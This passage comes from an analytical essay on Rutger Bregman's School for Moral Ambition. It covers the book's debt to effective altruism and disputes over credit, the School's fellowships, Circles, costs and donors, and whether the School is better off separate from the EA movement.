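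In chapter 6, Bregman visits Charity Entrepreneurship, now called Ambitious Impact, which is more clearly a product of the movement. He calls it a "Hogwarts for do-gooders". It gives would-be founders a researched idea, training and funding. Giving What We Can's *Joey Savoie* (2022), an interview with Charity Entrepreneurship's co-founder, gives the number of charities launched since 2018 as 18. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, put the number at more than 40 in its review of Bregman's book, including charities for immunisation and for more humane shrimp farming. Savoie had presented the project at the same 2018 EA conference as Mather.

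According to an organiser from EA Barcelona who commented on Gruban's review, Bregman never mentions these ties in the chapter itself. He reveals them later, in the chapter where he criticises EA, and she felt he treated them as incidental. Readers therefore spend a whole chapter admiring Charity Entrepreneurship as something separate from EA before they learn where it came from.

### The dispute over credit

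Gruban, who reviewed the German edition in January 2025, read it in one sitting and started recommending it to people who might prefer stories to 80,000 Hours' more theoretical advice. But he noticed that Bregman drew heavily on examples from EA while discussing the movement mainly in connection with FTX. He found only one footnote for 80,000 Hours among more than 500. He thought this departed from EA's habit of referring people to each other's organisations.

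The Barcelona organiser was harsher. She first complained before reading the book, then finished it, enjoyed it and found it motivating, but still thought that parts came "uncomfortably close to plagiarism". Her complaints are of uneven strength:

- **80,000 Hours.** She remembered a couple of footnotes and Gruban counted one. Either way, Bregman cites the organisation, but not where most readers would notice.
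- **Charity Entrepreneurship.** Bregman does disclose its origins, so her objection is to how late and how briefly he does it.
- **The three S's.** She found no acknowledgement of the ITN framework anywhere, and Gruban, who recognised the framework in the book, does not mention one either. Bregman introduces the test by asking what a set of problems have in common, and calls the answer "the three S's, if you will", as though he had just thought of it.

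The complaint about the three S's is the most convincing. Nobody owns the idea of working on large, neglected problems, and Mather reasoned in much the same way before EA existed. But Bregman knew the movement well, and his version has the same three parts as EA's. Readers also can't use the new name to find the EA literature on the test and its weaknesses.

Bregman had already presented the test without crediting EA in September 2022, before FTX collapsed, so the scandal probably doesn't explain the omission. That essay praised the movement by name, so he had no obvious wish to hide the connection. He may have regarded the test as common sense, or thought that a popular essay didn't need to explain its origins. By 2024, the test had a catchier name and no longer appeared beside warm praise of MacAskill.

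Other effective altruists defended Bregman's distance from the movement. One pointed out that the School wanted to launch in the United States, where EA's reputation was much worse than in Europe. The School's staff had also said they took inspiration from other movements, including Nader's. Another commenter wondered whether Bregman left out 80,000 Hours because he did not share its longtermist priorities. 80,000 Hours' *The world’s biggest problems* says AI might matter even more than ending diarrhoea or achieving world peace, whereas the School had begun with tobacco and alternative proteins.

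These are good reasons not to recommend 80,000 Hours, but they don't explain why Bregman would not credit it. He could have acknowledged its career ideas in one sentence and added that he disagreed with its priorities. One commenter also doubted that the organisation was useless to people who aren't longtermists, guessing that in 2024 more than a hundred people had taken a giving pledge or donated because of it, often to causes that help people now.

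Bregman did not hide his general debt to EA. Munch could tell from the book that he had mixed feelings about the movement but took some inspiration from it. A columnist for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, noticed so much overlap between the book and EA that she wondered whether he was trying to rescue "the EA baby from the bathwater". He has since supported the movement's writers. He endorsed the 2026 edition of Todd's book, and Penguin's *80,000 Hours* page quotes him: "If you’re worried about wasting your life, read this book." He also wrote the foreword to *Het beste wat je met je geld kunt doen* ("The best thing you can do with your money", 2026), a Dutch guide to effective giving with an appendix on EA.

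Giving What We Can did not complain about credit in its review, even though one reader found the organization mentioned only in a footnote. The reviewer disagreed only with the point about empowerment, used Bregman's themes to explain effective giving, and argued that anyone who would accept a 10% pay cut for a more meaningful job can afford the 10% Pledge. The reviewer ends by directly asking readers to take the pledge, in keeping with Bregman's finding about the power of being asked.

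## How does the School for Moral Ambition differ, and is it better off apart?

The School asks people to change their work, while Giving What We Can asks them to give a tenth of their income. Bregman told Prospect, a British magazine, that he and his co-founders like to see themselves as "the Robin Hoods of talent", because they try to lure high achievers away from corporate law, finance and the big consultancies. The founders include a former banker and a former consultant, according to the School's *A movement of ambitious idealists*. One founder also used to co-direct EA Netherlands, according to a comment under Gruban's review, so Bregman was not the School's only link to EA.

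### Circles and fellowships

Anyone can join a Moral Ambition Circle, a group of six to eight people who help each other work out how to do more good. According to the School for Moral Ambition's *Frequently Asked Questions*, members run the sessions themselves with free materials and use the three S's to choose a problem. They meet eight times for two to three hours and spend about as long preparing for each session, for a total of 32 to 48 hours.

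The School for Moral Ambition's *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far* (December 2025) put the membership at 20,000, up from about 9,000 earlier that year. About 1,400 people had joined a Circle, equal to about 7% of the membership. For many of the others, membership may mean little more than an account on a free online platform.

The fellowships are much more selective. Mid-career professionals train in advocacy for a month and then work for six months at an NGO or think tank on food, tobacco or fair taxation. Most receive a stipend, which the School puts at roughly $5,000 a month, but no guarantee of a job afterwards. The School's *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships* lists the World Health Organization and the European Policy Centre among the first group's hosts. American food fellows must first help raise the money for their own placements.

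The School has placed 92 fellows since 2024. Sixteen of the 22 in the first group were still active in their new fields in December 2025. Erin Roman joined the Smoke Free Partnership as a fellow and became its director. Joachim Verheyen testified before Moldova's parliament within months of starting, and the School credits him with helping to tighten tobacco laws there.

These results are encouraging but look less clear-cut under Bregman's own VORP test. The School picked its fellows from more than 1,400 applicants, and people so able and so keen to leave their jobs might have found another way into the field. Moldova might have passed its laws without Verheyen. The School could learn more by tracking how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected changed careers anyway.

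The School for Moral Ambition says it judges its fellowships by their results relative to their cost. Its *Support our Tax Fairness Fellowship* estimated operating costs of $235,000 for the tax programme. If that covers the eight fellows the school later planned to recruit, the cost is about $29,000 per fellow, and seven months of stipend would add another $35,000 each. That could easily be worth it for a fellow who stays in the field for ten years, but probably not for one who returns to consultancy after the placement.

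The School also tries to reach people before they start in consultancy. Its student programme began at Harvard, where it recruits students in their second year because that is when banks and consultancies recruit them. In September 2026, Bregman announced that the programme would expand to Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford (Bregman, 2026, *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video*). Twelve students on each campus will get $15,000 to spend a summer on problems such as lead poisoning, child poverty or AI safety.

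AI has also become one of the School's four main causes, under the name "AI In Europe". The School introduces this cause by saying that the United States controls 74% of computing power and Europe less than 7%. This focus is closer to Bregman's worry about concentrated power than to the fear of human extinction that motivates many effective altruists. The 92 fellows the School has counted so far all worked on tobacco, food or tax.

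### Seven principles and the problem of measurement

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups around the world, lists four core principles. Scope sensitivity means that helping a thousand people matters more than helping ten. Impartiality means caring about others equally, however distant they are. People with a scout mindset try to find out what is true instead of defending what they already believe. Recognizing tradeoffs means accepting that money and time spent on one problem cannot be spent on others.

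The School for Moral Ambition's principles, as currently worded in *our 7 founding principles*, are action, impact, radical compassion, open-mindedness, kindness, enthusiasm and perseverance. In 2025 the leader of the EA group in Lund, Sweden, compared the School's principles with EA's after corresponding with the School's community manager. He found a match for every EA principle except tradeoffs, and concluded that the School prefers strong action now to careful deliberation. That conclusion is a little harsh, since the School writes that it "must prioritize".

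He also called both movements explicitly consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their results. The School's principles are less clear on this, because it promises to do as much good as it can but also to treat people "always as ends in themselves". The phrase echoes Immanuel Kant and reflects a standard objection to judging by results alone. A rule against using people makes sense after Bankman-Fried, but the School does not explain what should happen when its two promises conflict.

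The Oxford Political Review's *‘Moral Ambition’ Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough* made a similar complaint about the book. Its reviewer found Bregman's main argument compelling but thought he never explained what "moral" means in moral ambition, assumed without argument that we should reduce suffering, and wrote as if good aims never conflict. A popular book can probably manage without a theory of why suffering is bad, as few readers doubt it. The objection about conflicting aims is stronger. Shrinking the livestock industry, for example, would help animals but hurt some farmers, and someone who has learned only to be kind and compassionate will not know how to weigh those effects.

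The same reviewer accused Bregman of ignoring government and treating individuals as the only source of power. This criticism is less convincing, because Clarkson, Nader and Coulter all got their results by changing laws.

Most of the School's fellows also try to change policy, which makes their results hard to count. The School says it is wary of "measurability bias", the tendency to favour work with countable results. When it cannot count results, it tries to build a "theory of change", a step-by-step account of how an activity should lead to the desired outcome. It sees this as an advantage because it can then take on whole systems. The Lund organiser admitted that most effective altruists had dismissed systemic change as too difficult or impossible to measure. When a new member of his group was excited about reforming education in Europe, the organiser had pointed him to J-PAL, a research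 centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.

This difference worried him most. If a few projects do far more good than the rest, people who don't measure are likely to choose one of the others. A theory of change can hide the problem because each step sounds plausible. Suppose a fellow has to reach the right officials, persuade them, get a law through parliament and see it enforced. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 6% chance. It may still be well worth trying if the law would save thousands of lives, but one needs at least rough numbers to tell.

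Another effective altruist replied that speculative bets on systemic change are compatible with EA, since some longtermist projects rest on similar reasoning. A third warned that without measurement people drift towards what feels good, brings status or suits their politics. The School's tax programme is an obvious case to check, because Bregman was famous for wanting to tax the rich long before the School evaluated the problem.

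Jacobin, a socialist magazine, made the opposite complaint, that Bregman is suspicious of systemic change and offers shallow self-help instead. This criticism fits the book better than the School, whose tax fellows may help build support for a global wealth tax. But a wealth tax would leave capitalism in place, so it might not satisfy Jacobin either. The Guerrilla Foundation made a more precise case for politics, arguing that a rich person who pays a fair share of tax while others don't mainly makes themselves poorer. It wants morally ambitious rich people to fight for treaties and tax authorities that bind everyone, which is close to what the tax fellows work on.

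A reviewer at the University of Notre Dame wrote that Bregman reduces impact to "what can be quantified and scaled" and separates it from virtue and relationships. This criticism applies more to the book, which estimates lives saved, than to the School's fellowships.

### Should people quit their jobs?

The School first advertised its fellowships as "We'll pay you to quit your job and make a lasting impact." In a comment on Gruban's review, someone who knows the animal advocacy field worried about people who quit without a fellowship. She wrote that there were few high-impact jobs for them. A handful had already come to her for advice, and her first thought was to ask whether they could get their old jobs back.

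The School now holds much the same view. It had expected more people to switch careers immediately, and found that the pressure to "go all in" could overwhelm people still unsure of their direction. Its impact report lists "Not everyone can or should quit their job" as one of its lessons, and the Circles offer less drastic options.

Another commenter under the review argued that donations can do more good than a typical job even for people who already work on an important problem. He started from Todd's estimate, based mostly on global health, that the best interventions in an area are about 10 times as effective as the mean, and perhaps 100 times. Take somebody with a random job in the area who gives 10% of their gross salary to the best interventions:

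good done by donating ÷ good done by the job = 0.1 × (effectiveness of the best ÷ effectiveness of the mean)

The donation does as much good as the job if the best interventions are 10 times better than the mean, and 10 times as much good if they are 100 times better.

The calculation depends on an employee's work doing exactly as much good as spending their salary on an average intervention would, although a talented employee may be worth several times their pay. It also depends on the donor recognising the best interventions, and on those interventions being able to use more money equally well. The commenter then raised his result to between 10 and 100 times, supposing that ten times as many people have ordinary jobs as have the best ones. That does not follow, because the number of ordinary jobs does not determine how much good each of them does.

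He was also comparing a donation with a random job, whereas the School tries to move people into particularly useful ones. Imagine a consultant who earns €150,000 a year and gives €15,000 of it to an excellent charity. If she worked there instead, her work would be worth €100,000 a year to the charity. If the next-best candidate would do the job 80% as well for the same salary, hiring the consultant adds €20,000 of value, which is more than her donation. If that candidate would do it 90% as well, she adds only €10,000 and should stay in consultancy, at least by this measure. So the advice to quit is best for people with skills that a charity cannot easily find elsewhere.

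The School itself has begun to promote something similar to earning to give. It finds applicants for Founding to Give, a programme that Ambitious Impact runs for people who want to start technology companies. Participants promise to give effective charities at least half of their personal proceeds above $900,000 from a future sale, so a founder who made $3 million would owe at least $1.05 million. The School explains that in its first year it noticed a lack of money for high-impact projects, which is hard to reconcile with Bregman's view that talent is scarcer than money. The programme is "particularly excited" about several fields, including financial technology, the industry FTX was in.

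### The School's donors

One argument for staying apart from EA is that the school avoids depending on EA's main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists it as the group's largest donor. A commenter under Gruban's review compared it, with some reservations, to a planet with satellites, because organisations that depend on it have to worry whenever its thinking changes. If Bregman disagreed with its priorities, he had good reason not to start another organisation that depended on it.

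The School has nevertheless taken money from EA-linked funders. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of €400,000 over two years for the European protein fellowships, according to Longterm Wiki's *The School for Moral Ambition*. The School for Moral Ambition's *how we are funded* also lists two other EA-linked funders, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. But Bregman has contributed about €1.75 million from his book and talks, more than four times the protein grant. Losing Coefficient Giving's support would hurt the fellowships but probably not force the School to close.

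Critics on the left are more troubled by the School's other rich donors. In 2025, the journalist Tim Schwab reported in *He built a brand criticizing billionaires. Are billionaires now bankrolling his work?* that the School had raised $5.7 million. When he asked who had given the money, Bregman's agent, Anne Strunk, sent him a list that left out the Gates Foundation. He found the foundation mentioned in a document on the School's website. Its support had begun weeks before a media tour in which Bregman praised Bill Gates's work on malaria.

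Strunk replied that there was "no secret or hidden funding" and that donors did not influence the School's work. She agreed that the information should be easier to find and said the School was redesigning its website.

The Gates Foundation's *The School for Moral Ambition* (2025) records a grant of $75,000, or about 1.3% of what the School had raised. The grant is a poor explanation for Bregman's praise of Gates, since Schwab himself quotes him calling Gates a "really, really genuine" philanthropist in 2019. The School's incomplete donor list is harder to excuse, especially from an organisation led by a critic of billionaire philanthropy. The School now names donors of €30,000 or more and has them sign an agreement that they have no influence over its strategy, but it doesn't publish the size of most gifts.

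Schwab also saw a conflict of interest in the food programme, because Gates has reportedly invested in meat substitutes. The School discloses a more direct conflict, as two board members who are also founding funders have invested in funds that hold sustainable protein companies. It says that management chooses the fellowship topics after independent research, without the board's involvement. Schwab complained that the School barely mentioned taxing the wealthy, but tax fairness is now one of its main causes.

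Anita Naidu, an engineer and humanitarian who once gave the School a talk on systemic racism, objects to its whole approach. In *How Elites Rebrand Power as Virtue* (CounterPunch, 2025), she wrote that it teaches privileged people to feel righteous when it should be handing power to those who suffer injustice. She says the School answered her detailed criticism by praising its tone and citing "capacity constraints". Her objection would apply even if every donor were beyond reproach, because the School's management chooses the causes and highly qualified professionals do the work. The host organisations rated the fellows 9.4 out of 10, but this measures only the hosts' opinion.

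Naidu also points out that the cryptocurrency billionaire Mike Novogratz owns the School's American office. The School thanks his foundation, Galaxy Gives, for reduced rent in Manhattan. Accepting reduced rent is very different from depending on a donor like Bankman-Fried, but the arrangement may surprise people who joined the School to get away from crypto money.

### Is it better off apart?

The Lund organiser thought that separation protected both movements. If the School's lobbying went wrong, nobody would blame EA, and people who disliked EA because of Bankman-Fried could join the School instead. Some evidence suggests that the School reaches new people. In Germany, Gruban noticed that it had attracted the political economist Maja Göpel and the entrepreneur Waldemar Zeiler, neither of whom was associated with EA.

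But some of its supporters come from EA. One commenter recognised several people from EA circles in a photograph of the School's touring bus. She worked on global health, felt that EA's energy was going into AI, and could imagine somebody like her slowly drifting to the School. EA would then lose a member, though this would be no loss to the world if she would otherwise have given up.

The organiser was less impressed by the School's size. He wrote that, if he were strict about impact, its 9,000 members would count as only about 90 effective altruists unless they researched their priorities. He based this estimate on the hundredfold difference in impact between the best options and ordinary ones.

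This assumes that all effective altruists choose the best options and that none of the School's members do. Suppose ordinary work is worth 1 and the best work 100. If only one in five effective altruists does the best work, their average is 20.8, and 9,000 School members doing ordinary work equal about 430 effective altruists. If just 1% of the School's members find the best work, the total value of their work nearly doubles, from 9,000 to 17,910. But members who have only signed up may be worth close to zero, in which case 90 is too high.

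Another effective altruist replied that if 1% of the global middle class gave effectively, they would far exceed EA's current funding even if each person had a hundredth of the impact. If that class numbers 3 billion, 1% of it is 30 million people, equivalent to 300,000 effective altruists. The School is nowhere near that. The same person made a better point about politics, where specialists and broad movements need each other, so their impact can't be measured simply by adding up what each person achieves. Experts can design rules for AI or a plan to prevent pandemics, but they will struggle to get them adopted if few voters care.

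Separation may also weaken the School's standards. One person who had met many people at the School reported that the founders and early staff thought hard about impact, while newer fellows and employees cared about effective giving but seemed to have thought little about which problems to choose. The same person had heard "moral ambition" used for vaguely benevolent activities, with no mention of the three S's. This is only one person's impression, but it would make sense if the School grew faster than it could pass on its methods.

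The Barcelona organiser who complained about credit had a more practical worry about what would happen if a Circle started in her city and EA Barcelona offered to cooperate. Because the School's website did not mention EA, the Circle's members might wonder why a group with a worse reputation was claiming to be part of nearly the same movement. Others advised her to give the School time to develop its own culture, after which it could work with EA as an equal. That makes sense for merging or sharing a brand, but the School could reduce the confusion now by explaining its connection to EA on its website. It already cooperates with Ambitious Impact, and it joined EA Netherlands and two Dutch giving groups for a sponsored walk.
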